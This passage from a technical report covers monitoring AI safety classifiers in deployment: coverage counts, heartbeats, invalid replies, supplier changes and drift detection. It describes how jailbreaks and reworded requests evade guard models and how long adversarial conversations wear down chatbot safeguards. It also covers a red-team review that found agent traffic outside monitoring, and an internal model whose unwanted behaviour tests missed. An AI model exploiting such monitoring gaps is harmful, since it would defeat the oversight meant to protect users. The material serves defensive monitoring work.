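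These figures probably understate what a determined opponent could do. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so the jailbreaks changed for other reasons, such as chatbots learning to refuse the old ones. The team produced about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks by sampling from just 76 originals according to their popularity on a website. Piet and colleagues also assumed that a prompt's correct label never changes, so they could not test the effect of a change in which prompts are dangerous.

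Other results suggest how far detection can fall when only a request's form changes. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave LlamaGuard, a widely used guard model from Meta, 100 unsafe prompts in plain language, and it caught 72. When they put the same requests into three forms that were new to the model, it caught 50, 20 and 12. Among the DeepMind probes in the table that were trained only on short prompts, the one with the best long-prompt results missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks but 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

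### Use in conditions the tests did not include

Developers often test an assistant's safeguards with single messages, even though people talk to it for hours. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that the company's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates the safeguards many messages later.

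Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured this kind of decline in three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each model, a second copy played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful goals, and a separate classifier judged every reply. The share of safe replies fell from 85% to 100% at first, to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply, and to 15% to 44% by the fifty-first. A test that stopped after one message would have missed this decline.

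As a conversation gets longer, the user's persistence and the model's own earlier concessions also build up, so the result does not show that length itself does the damage. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of medical advice for people who say they intend to treat themselves, the share of unsafe answers rose from 26.4% in the first reply to 63.0% in the second, then fell to 53.1% in the third. Of the conversations that began safely, 61.4% later became unsafe. The rise came as early as the second reply, so the follow-up question probably mattered more than the length.

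Studies of input length give mixed results. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues padded the instructions for AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%, Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80% and fell by at least half, and GPT-5's stayed high. GPT-4.1-nano also became much worse at harmless tasks, so its higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean it became safer. In *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), one model answered factual questions more accurately as conversations grew. Another, given misleading material, became less accurate and admitted ignorance less often. An operator therefore has to test its own model at the lengths its users reach.

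OpenAI has reported progress since its first statement. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it announced that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so outsiders can't work out how many unsafe responses remain. A rate above 95% can't improve by 50%, so the newer test must have been harder or stricter.

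Agents that work alone for long periods raise the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model had shown unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company noticed because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

Conversation length is a degradation factor that is easy to measure, although its effect on detection is not. A company can count the conversations that run longer than any it has tested, and it should treat the miss rate in those conversations as unknown.

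### How often failures give no warning

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reviews 50 failures of deployed AI systems and classes a failure as silent if no monitoring alert went off and people discovered it through an audit, manual review or complaint. Fourteen are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised company experience. Of the other 36, which the public can verify, 19 (53%) were silent. None of the four infrastructure failures, such as crashes and slow responses, was silent.

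The percentage is not a reliable estimate of how often AI failures are silent. Even a random sample of 36 would leave a plausible range of about 37% to 68%, and this sample is not random because Bajaj picked cases with documented harm, largely from court records, regulators, company reports and the press. A failure that nobody has discovered cannot be on the list, and minor failures that an alert caught early rarely make the news. Five of the 19 silent cases are failures of the measurement itself, which Bajaj counts as silent by definition. Without that category, the count is 14 of 31, or 45%.

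Bajaj also labelled all the cases alone. A second engineer checked 20 of them, but only for the type of failure and not for whether it was silent. One case, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, is not a learned model, and only four of the public cases involve model drift. The review shows that serious failures can get past ordinary monitoring, but an operator should not use its 53% figure in a risk calculation.

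### Why a constant failure rate does not fit

The proof test formula assumes that failures occur randomly at a constant rate, which is reasonable for many valves. In a fleet of 1,000 valves with the earlier rate of 0.000002 hidden failures per hour, about 18 would fail in a year, at different times and mostly for separate reasons. An engineer can pool the valves' test results and predict roughly how many will fail next year.

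A model's misses are systematic. Every copy of a classifier has the same parameters, so a request that gets past one copy will almost certainly get past the others. A company that runs the classifier on 1,000 servers still has only one detector, and a backup copy would catch practically nothing that the first one missed. Two copies of a model facing a new attack share nearly all their failures, compared with one in ten for the two valves in the earlier example.

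The model's miss rate rises in response to particular events rather than with hours of operation. For example, an attack may spread, the product may begin to accept longer documents, or a supplier may replace the model. Bajaj describes how developers using GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface in March 2023 reported that its behaviour had changed without an announced update. The change took about a week to come to light, through posts on developer forums. An unannounced update can affect every customer's application at once. The smoother rise in miss rate in *JailbreaksOverTime* probably combines the effects of many small events, as one popular jailbreak after another replaced those in the training data.

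A simple calculation shows what this does to an average. Suppose that twice a year a new form of attack appears, that it soon accounts for 30% of dangerous requests, and that the classifier misses 88% of them, as LlamaGuard did with the hardest of the three forms. The company needs three months to discover each new form and retrain. During those months the miss rate is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 88% ≈ 30%

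The classifier's miss rate is 5% for half of the year, well within its 10% limit, and 30% for the other half, three times the limit. The yearly average is about 17%, but the miss rate isn't close to that on any day.

The average here depends on how often such events occur and how long each one goes undiscovered. If the company discovered each one in two weeks instead of three months, the average would fall to about 7%. Repeating the same test more often would not shorten that time, because a test set that predates the new attack contains no examples of it. The classifier would pass the test every day, just as a valve passes its yearly test when it has a fault the test cannot detect.

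Adelard's suggestion to treat a model's failures as random remains useful for the narrower purpose of estimating, from a random sample, how many of today's dangerous requests the model misses. The sample does not indicate how long that estimate will hold, because that depends on events outside the model.

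## Checking that the model runs and sees everything it should

The easiest health checks need only logs and a clock, not labels or expert judgement. They should come first because even a classifier that catches every dangerous request it sees can't stop one that never reaches it. In the chain calculation for the chatbot company, gaps in coverage let through 6.4 dangerous requests a day, more than the classifier missed.

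### Counting what reaches the model

To measure coverage, a company compares the number of requests it served with the number the classifier scored. The two counts have to come from different systems. If the classifier's software supplies both, a request that never reaches it is missing from both, and coverage comes out at 100%. Billing records, or the servers that send answers to users, can provide an independent count of requests served.

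The example company scores 1,000,000 requests a day at 94% coverage, so it must serve about 1,063,800. One day's figures might look like this:

| Route | Served | Scored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 600,500 | 600,000 | 99.9% |
| Current app | 300,200 | 300,000 | 99.9% |
| Programming interface | 100,100 | 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Old app | 63,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,063,800 | 1,000,000 | 94.0% |

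The total could mean that every route misses a little traffic. The breakdown by route shows that three routes are nearly complete and the fourth has no classifier. Breaking the counts down by product and model version as well reveals gaps while they are still small. If engineers release a new version of the chatbot to 1% of users and forget to connect the classifier, total coverage falls only from 94% to about 93%, but coverage for the new version is zero.

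Totals can also agree by accident. Software often resends a request when a connection fails, so the classifier may score one request twice and miss another. If each request has an identifier, the company can match the two lists to find the requests that were never scored, then run the classifier on them. That is too late to block anything, but it shows whether dangerous requests are more common on the unscored routes.

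*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an outside review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). The review estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of traffic from its internal Codex coding agents. Constantin also reports that OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked this. The review's estimate for internal coding agents implies that 0.8% of their traffic was outside monitoring, while OpenAI's own figure, reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand in March 2026, was less than 0.1%. The dates and definitions may differ, but a gap that large is a good reason to have someone outside the monitoring team measure coverage.

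### Telling a quiet monitor from a dead one

A monitor that has stopped raises no alerts, and neither does a working monitor when nothing dangerous happens. How soon the silence should worry anyone depends on how often alerts normally come. If they arrive independently at an average rate of r per day, the chance of seeing none in t days is

e^(−r × t)

The chatbot company's classifier flags about 5,095 requests a day, or 3.5 a minute. If it is working, five minutes without a flag would happen by chance in only about 2 of every 100 million five-minute periods, so the flag count alone is enough to show that the classifier has stopped. A hospital monitor that averages two alerts a day sends none on about 14% of days, even when it is working. A monitor of AI agents that averages one alert a month has about a 5% chance of sending none for three months, so it could stop working for most of a quarter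 before the lack of alerts looked unusual.

Monitors that rarely send alerts therefore need a heartbeat, a signal they send at fixed intervals to show that they are working. A second program raises an alarm if the signal does not arrive. Like the shutdown valve that needs power to stay open, this arrangement makes the failure obvious. The second program has to run on separate equipment, or one fault could stop both.

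A heartbeat shows only that the part of the system sending it is running. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (2020), a study of the US Veterans Affairs health system, describes alerts that never came although the software was running. In one case, a clinician had chosen to receive notifications only for abnormal test results, but a laboratory test had no cutoff value on file, so the software did not mark an abnormal result as abnormal and the clinician missed it. In other cases, inactivated radiology codes failed to trigger notifications. These alerts followed simple rules rather than a learned model, but a barrier model's alerts can fail to reach the people who need them in the same way.

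A better heartbeat sends a fixed test case along the whole route, from the point where requests enter to the screen where a reviewer would see the alert. Sending one harmless case and one obviously dangerous one also reveals whether the model is stuck on a single value, as the gauge at Buncefield was. Passing these tests is not evidence that the model can still handle difficult cases.

### Replies that are not scores

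A model can receive a request on time and still return something other than a score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studied this in reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before answering. The hidden text counts towards the limit on the reply's length. If the limit is tight, the model uses it up before reaching the answer and returns an empty reply.

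Leong asked three such models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the danger of 100 prompts from 0 to 1. Half of the prompts were attacks. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score. With 500 tokens, each returned 99 or 100 valid scores, which separated the attacks from the harmless prompts perfectly.

Leong's software converted empty replies to a default score of 1.0, the most dangerous value. As a result, 12 of 31 models in an initial screen appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous, and Leong first suspected that their training was the cause. If the default had been 0, the same fault would have let every attack through without an error message. Leong presents that case as a hypothetical and has no data on how common such a setting is.

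A moderate limit can be harder to notice than a very tight one. For o3, Leong fitted the share of valid replies at a limit of T tokens with the curve

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (T − T50)))

where T50 is the limit at which half the replies are valid and k sets how steeply the curve rises. For harmless prompts, T50 was 46 tokens and k was 0.173. For attacks, T50 was 117. At a limit of 100 tokens, the curve puts the share of valid replies to harmless prompts at about 99.99%, but only 45% of the attacks in the test received a valid score.

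If the chatbot company used o3 with that limit, and its dangerous requests behaved like Leong's attacks, about 88 of the million harmless requests and 55 of the 100 dangerous ones would come back without a score each day. The overall share of valid replies would still be 99.99%, so an operator whose dashboard showed only that figure would not notice that more than half of the dangerous requests went unscored.

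The result for attacks comes from one model and about 20 prompts at each limit. The attacks also contained computer-generated strings of characters, so the model may have used the extra tokens because of the strings or the length of the prompts rather than the danger. Even so, a company that sets its limit by testing ordinary requests could set it too low, since by Leong's calculation o3 needs 59 tokens to return valid scores for 90% of harmless prompts and 164 for 90% of attacks.

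Leong's remedy is to count an empty reply as a failure. The same rule should apply to any reply that is not a number on the scale, since Leong's files include two off-scale scores, 5.0 and 1945.0. In the coverage count, a request with an invalid reply is unscored. The rule is still needed with a higher token limit, because GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini returned no valid score for any of ten attacks even with at least 200 tokens. An empty reply might itself be a sign of danger, but Leong did not test this.

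### Failing open and failing closed

If no valid score arrives, a barrier can fail open and let the request through, or fail closed and block it. In the earlier example, where the classifier was down 0.1% of the time, failing closed would refuse about 1,000 harmless requests a day, while failing open would let through about one dangerous request every ten days. Many companies would choose to fail open given those figures. With the 100-token limit, however, failing open would let through 55 dangerous requests a day, and failing closed would refuse only 88 harmless ones.

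The choice therefore depends on whether failures occur mainly in dangerous cases, which a company can't tell from the failure rate alone. As a third option, the company may be able to hold all 143 requests without a score for review. At two minutes each, they would add less than five hours a day to the 170 hours reviewers already spend. A large outage would leave far too many requests to review this way, so the company needs to decide in advance how to handle them.

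An outage at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other businesses, caused both visible and less visible failures. Cloudflare's customers can block automated visitors using a score from a machine learning model, which reads a regularly updated file of input traits. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled that file with duplicate entries, taking it from its usual 60 or so traits to more than the software's limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025).

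Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its software at the time. The new version returned error pages, which blocked traffic whether or not it was dangerous. The old version reported no errors but gave every request a score of zero. Zero marked a visitor as a bot, so customers who blocked bots turned away large numbers of real people. As in Leong's experiment, the way the system failed depended on the default value. If zero had marked a visitor as human, the old version would have let every bot through.

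An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, but Cloudflare needed about three hours to restore most traffic, partly because its engineers first suspected an attack. Among other improvements, Cloudflare plans to add more switches for turning off individual features across the whole network. Such a switch can end an outage quickly, but turning off a barrier model makes the barrier fail open, so this should immediately show up as a drop in coverage.

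Cloudflare's email security service had a milder problem when it lost access to a source of data on the reputation of internet addresses. It continued to process email, but detected spam less accurately. Its heartbeat and coverage could both have looked normal. To catch this kind of failure, a company also has to count the cases that the model scored without one of its usual data sources.

A monitor that only raises alerts can't fail closed by blocking something. A hospital can't pause a patient's illness while it repairs a server, so it needs an alarm that warns the nurses when the monitor is down and a plan for extra rounds until it works again. The operator of an AI agent, by contrast, can pause the agent.

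### Changes by the operator or a supplier

A model may run with full coverage and valid scores and still differ from the system that the company tested, sometimes because something outside the model has changed. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected settings from 498 breast X-ray systems in the UK and found seven models of machine, each with two to seven versions of its workstation software in use. It cites an earlier study in which an upgrade to the image processing, hardly visible to the human eye, made an AI system recall about four times as many cases. The rate returned to normal after the threshold was adjusted. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Google's mammography system also needed a new threshold when researchers tried it at 12 sites.

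A fourfold rise in recalls is easy to notice, but an upgrade that lowered the scores would reduce recalls and increase missed cancers, and busy staff might welcome the lighter workload. The header of each image file records the software version and processing settings, which Mackenzie and colleagues used for their audit. A hospital could store this information with every AI score and compare recall rates before and after each upgrade.

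Changing suppliers can also remove part of a barrier. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (2023) describes a hospital that replaced the database behind its prescribing alerts with a cheaper one. The new database covered fewer drugs and gave no warnings about duplicate prescriptions or drugs unsuitable for a patient's disease. Its updates came weekly rather than monthly, so a check on whether the database was up to date would have shown an improvement.

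Simple counts can settle arguments about whether a change did harm. In *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (2023), hospital staff reported that infusion pumps had stopped receiving flow rates automatically from patients' electronic orders. People at first dismissed recent software upgrades as the cause. Then the pump data showed over 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 in the previous two months. The upgrades were the cause, and after the fix the pump data confirmed that the function worked again.

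Language model services have had similar failures. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently reduced the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problems at first looked like normal variation and that, in the worst hour, 16% of requests to one model went to the wrong servers. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's acknowledgement that its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September.

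These bugs affected the quality of answers, but a classifier depends on the same kind of infrastructure. If the classifier failed completely on 16% of requests, its miss rate would rise from 5% to about 20%, but a test on a healthy server would still measure a miss rate of 5%. Test cases therefore have to go through the same routing as real requests, and the company should break its results down by server.

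Anthropic had another series of problems in spring 2026, this time from changes to its coding product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) identifies three:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how much the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| Bug in a feature meant to clear old reasoning once, after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | It cleared reasoning on every turn, so the model seemed forgetful |
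| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | Lower coding quality |

None of these changes altered the models' parameters, so a record of the model version alone would not have revealed them. The instruction about short answers had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later found a drop of 3% on one evaluation. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the resulting complaints seemed vague and inconsistent. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, also made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce.

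Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same build as the public, run a broad set of tests for every change to the product's standing instructions, and release risky changes gradually. The equivalent for a barrier model is to test the whole configuration, including the model, instructions, threshold, token limit and serving software, and to measure the miss rate again whenever any of these changes.

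### Detecting a changed model behind an interface

A company that runs its own classifier can detect most unplanned changes by replaying the same stored requests every day and comparing the scores with the previous day's. Language models reached through a supplier's interface are harder to check because the same prompt can produce different answers even when nothing has changed, so the test has to compare distributions of answers.

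Some suppliers provide log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detects changes to a model by requesting a single token and checking whether the log probabilities shift over time. Hourly sampling costs about $0.14 a year per interface at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that need longer answers. In tests on deliberately altered models, the single-token method also detected changes better than the other two, with an AUC of 0.915 against 0.670 and 0.878.

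The same study followed 189 commercial interfaces for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them (15%). The suppliers did not confirm these changes, so some may be false alarms, although the test ignored small shifts and allowed for interfaces that normally vary a lot.

Many suppliers do not provide log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two tokens, because a small change in the model has the largest effect there. For example, a shift in log odds that raises a token's probability from 50% to 60% would raise a probability of 99% only to 99.3%. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest that relies on text alone, and the study applied it to 131 interfaces.

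These near-ties differ from model to model, so the search has to start again for each interface. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by sending the same set of prompts to every interface. It also adds up the evidence so that an operator can check the result at any time. With an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level, an operator who checked every hour and stopped at the first positive result would get a false alarm far more than 5% of the time.

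None of these tests measures how well the model detects dangerous requests. A change they find may be a supplier's update that improved the model, and a change that affects only a few kinds of dangerous request may not alter the answers to the test prompts. If a test finds a change, the miss rate and false alarm rate on file may describe a model that the company no longer uses.

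## Watching for change when there are no labels

A classifier can score every request on time, with its configuration unchanged, and still miss more dangerous requests than it did last month. Engineers can check this directly by comparing its verdicts with labels, the correct answers for individual cases. But labelling takes reviewers' time, and some correct answers are known only months later. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, explains that engineers therefore use changes in inputs and predictions as stand-ins for performance.

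Some methods only detect that the inputs or scores have changed, while others estimate how many errors the model now makes. They take little compute, but each depends on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from inputs and scores alone.

### Comparing recent scores with a reference

The usual method starts with a reference window, a set of scores from a period when labelled tests showed that the model worked. The operator keeps this set fixed, because continually updating it would hide a slow decline, since each week would look much like the week before.

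The operator then collects the latest scores in a second window and measures how much the two sets differ. A common measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. For any score x, F(x) is the share of scores in a window that are at or below x. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

D = largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Suppose the ten reference scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.70, and the ten most recent are 0.04, 0.08, 0.13, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90.

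| Score x | Reference scores at or below x | Recent scores at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The KS distance is 0.6. Two sets of ten scores from the same source would differ by at least that much about 5% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a change. With 100 scores in each window, a distance above about 0.19 would be equally rare by chance, and a distance of 0.6 would be very strong evidence of a change.

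Those percentages apply to a single comparison, but a monitor repeats the comparison after every new case, with a window that overlaps almost completely with the previous one. Leong instead runs the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts in which nothing changes, records the largest KS distance in each stream, and sets the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. This accounts for the overlap and the length of the stream. The level is still imprecise, because the 97th percentile of 50 values depends on the two largest.

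This kind of alarm, called a drift alarm, signals a change in the whole stream of scores, whereas a classifier's flag applies to a single request. A drift alarm is false if nothing has changed.

### What a score monitor can detect

Leong tested the monitor on four safety classifiers. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, harmful requests in Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English), or real jailbreaks. Leong ran every combination of five kinds of change and two window sizes 20 times on each classifier, for a total of 800 runs.

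In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the drift alarm went off after the switch and did not go off on a parallel stream without a change. In the other 106 runs, it went off before the switch, on the parallel stream, or both. It never failed to go off. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Averages for each pairing of classifier and change ranged from about 24 prompts for one classifier on real jailbreaks to 94 for another on Singlish.

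These runs are an easy case because the stream switched from all harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong cautions that the experiment measures detection of changes in scores, not losses in accuracy. A classifier would set off the drift alarm by correctly giving the harmful prompts high scores.

A successful attack can have the opposite effect. Leong collected 22 attacks that one classifier had wrongly given low scores. Most of their scores looked like those of harmless prompts, and the monitor failed to detect the attacks in 38 of 40 runs. The small number of attacks may have contributed, but the problem is general, because a missed attack adds one more low score to a stream of mostly low scores.

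Dangerous cases are also often too rare to change the distribution much. If a share p of the traffic changes, the KS distance between the old and new distributions cannot exceed p. The example chatbot company receives about 100 dangerous requests per million, so even if every one of them went from a score near 1 to a score near 0, the KS distance would be at most 0.0001. Distinguishing a gap that small from chance would take about 370 million scores in each window, or a year of traffic, and ordinary changes in what people ask would hide it. In one of Leong's simulations, the KS monitor with a window of 100 detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of the prompts changed.

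A score monitor is therefore best at detecting sudden, widespread changes, like the Cloudflare fault that gave every request a score of zero. It can also help where danger is more common, as on a hospital ward, or where an operator can split the traffic into narrow streams, for example by language or product. The chatbot company can infer almost nothing about its miss rate from a score monitor that raises no alarms.

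### Setting the alarm on realistic traffic

The monitor's false alarm rate depends heavily on the traffic used to set the alarm level. In another experiment, Leong set the level using harmless prompts from one source, then ran the monitor on harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing. The rate of false drift alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. When Leong reset the level using a representative sample of the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%.

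An operator should therefore set the level on its own traffic, over a period long enough to include weekends, holidays and every product. But if the classifier is already missing a new kind of attack during that period, the attack becomes part of the reference, so the operator also needs to check labelled traffic from the same period.

The amount of data matters too. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five drift detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on census records that did not change. One was the population stability index (PSI), a measure that banks often use. It sorts values into bins and adds up

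(p − q) × ln(p / q)

over the bins, where p and q are the recent and reference shares in each. By convention, a value above 0.2 sets off an alarm. With 50 records a day, PSI gave a false drift alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than 2, and with 300 on none. With ten bins and a large reference, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n records. For n = 50, that is 0.18, already close to the alarm level before anything has changed.

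### Estimating errors instead of change

An operator mainly wants to know whether the model makes more errors, and a change in the inputs may not affect that. An operator can estimate the error rate by reweighting an old labelled test. Suppose that in the old test, a hospital's model was wrong for 5% of patients under 65 and 15% of older patients, who made up 20% of the total. The overall error rate was 7%. If older patients now make up half of the total, the estimate rises to 10%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a general version, which weights each labelled case by how much more or less common its features have become. Like most such estimates, it assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed, which in the example means that each age group has kept its old error rate.

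Another family of methods uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own verdict. If those probabilities were accurate, the average confidence would equal the share of correct verdicts. They are often too high, so later methods correct them with a labelled test. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes one such method from 2021, called Difference of Confidence. If the model had 90% accuracy in the labelled test and its average confidence has since dropped from 96% to 91%, the method subtracts those five points from the 90% and estimates 85% accuracy.

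Average Thresholded Confidence, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), uses a confidence cut-off to estimate accuracy on unlabelled cases. Suppose the model got 920 of 1,000 labelled cases right. The method picks the confidence value that exactly 920 of those cases exceed. If only 850 of 1,000 new cases exceed the same value, the estimated accuracy is 85%. Some correct cases can fall below the cut-off and some wrong ones above it, so the estimate is useful only if these errors still cancel out on the new cases.

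A cut-off that worked last year may fail after a large change, so the 2025 method tracks gradual change step by step and requests some new labels. The method assumes that change is smooth, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that an abrupt change in the relation between inputs and answers breaks this assumption. The paper also warns that a model may still report high confidence in verdicts that have become wrong.

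*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested safety classifiers that work on embeddings, the lists of numbers another model uses to represent texts. Small disturbances were added to the embeddings to imitate an update of that model. The classifiers failed with a disturbance of only 1% to 2%. Their average confidence could stay at 70% to 75% while their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of harmful and harmless cases they got right) was 50% to 55%, about the same as guessing. At the largest disturbance, only 36% of the high-confidence verdicts were correct. Added noise is a crude imitation of a real update, but the result is a strong reason not to use average confidence as a health check after an upstream model changes.

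The chatbot company would learn little from even a good estimate of accuracy, because the dangerous requests it receives are so rare that missing them would barely change overall accuracy. Estimating accuracy is more useful where dangerous cases are common.

### Disagreement between models

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar cases but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the training data does not determine the answer. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so growing disagreement may be a sign of growing error.

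Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this idea into a monitor called D3M. It has three steps:

1. Train: the team trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one. The network's normal verdict comes from the average of that range.
2. Calibrate: the team draws a batch of m cases, without labels, from data that resemble the training data. It samples K alternative sets of verdicts from the range, calculates how often each set disagrees with the normal verdicts, and keeps the highest of the K rates. Repeating this with many batches shows how high the rate gets when nothing has changed.
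3. Deploy: the monitor calculates the same highest rate for a batch of m new cases. It raises an alarm if the result reaches the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration values, where α is the accepted rate of false drift alarms.

Suppose α is 5% and the team calibrates with 1,000 batches. If the highest disagreement rate was below 12% in 950 of them, the alarm level is 12%. A new batch with a rate of 17% would set off the alarm.

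Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. They first trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on later half-years. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, while some of the other methods flagged the harmless changes. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and ran it on data that included more and more patients from other age groups. Performance clearly fell, and all the methods detected the change, so D3M's main advantage here was that it raised few false alarms.

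Its results on small batches are less reliable. The table compares the share of harmful changes that D3M detected on three public datasets, with α at 10%, with the share detected by Detectron, an earlier method that also uses disagreement.

| Data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
| Everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
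| Tissue slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

On the heart disease records, doubling the batch from 10 to 20 cases lowered the detection rate, and the rate for 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten repetitions. Detectron did better than D3M on two of the three datasets at 50 cases, but it needs the original training data and must train more models while the system is in use. D3M needs neither, which matters to a hospital that may not keep old patient records on the monitoring machine. But D3M needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a classifier through an interface generally can't use it.

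Nguyen and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of D3M detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones, given enough cases. The proof assumes that the correct answer for any given input stays the same.

### Why every such method needs an assumption

Suppose the chatbot company's million daily requests include 100 questions about a routine function of a common program, and the classifier gives them all low scores. If the questions are harmless, the classifier misses 5 of 100 dangerous requests, or 5%. But if somebody has published a flaw in the program, the answers would help an attacker take over other people's computers, so those 100 questions are dangerous too. The classifier then misses 105 of 200 dangerous requests, or 52.5%, even though users sent exactly the same requests in both cases.

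Any method that uses only inputs and scores receives the same data in both worlds, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. If it raises an alarm in 5% of weeks in the first world, where every alarm is false, it also does so in 5% of weeks in the second, where the classifier misses more than half of the dangerous requests. A larger model or more traffic would not help, because the two worlds differ only in the correct answers. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs a similar formal case, in which the input distribution stays the same while random errors corrupt the correct answers.

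A method can distinguish such worlds only by assuming that one of them does not occur. The assumption differs from method to method:

| Method | Assumption | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing score distributions | A loss of detection changes the scores of many cases | A few attacks that receive low scores |
| Reweighting an old labelled test | Each kind of input keeps its error rate, and the old test includes every kind | Requests in a language that the old test lacks |
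| Confidence with a cut-off | Confidence and correctness keep the same relation | An update to the model that supplies the embeddings |
| Following gradual change | The change is smooth | A new attack that spreads overnight |
| D3M | Correct answers stay the same, and plausible models disagree where the main one is wrong | A newly published flaw, or an error that all plausible models share |

An operator who knows the setting can judge whether an assumption is reasonable. For a model that reads X-rays, the definition of a fracture will stay the same next year and most changes will come from patients and machines, so D3M is a reasonable choice. For a classifier facing attackers, every assumption in the table will probably fail at some point.

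### When input alarms and performance diverge

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated the second world in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*. They used a survey on mental health in technology companies and a classifier that predicts whether an employee has sought treatment. The classifier relies heavily on one answer, whether mental health problems interfere with the person's work. They built a statistical model that generates artificial survey responses, then weakened the link between work interference and treatment by up to 50%, in 20 steps of 500 responses. This represents employees who have the same problems as before but increasingly deal with them alone.

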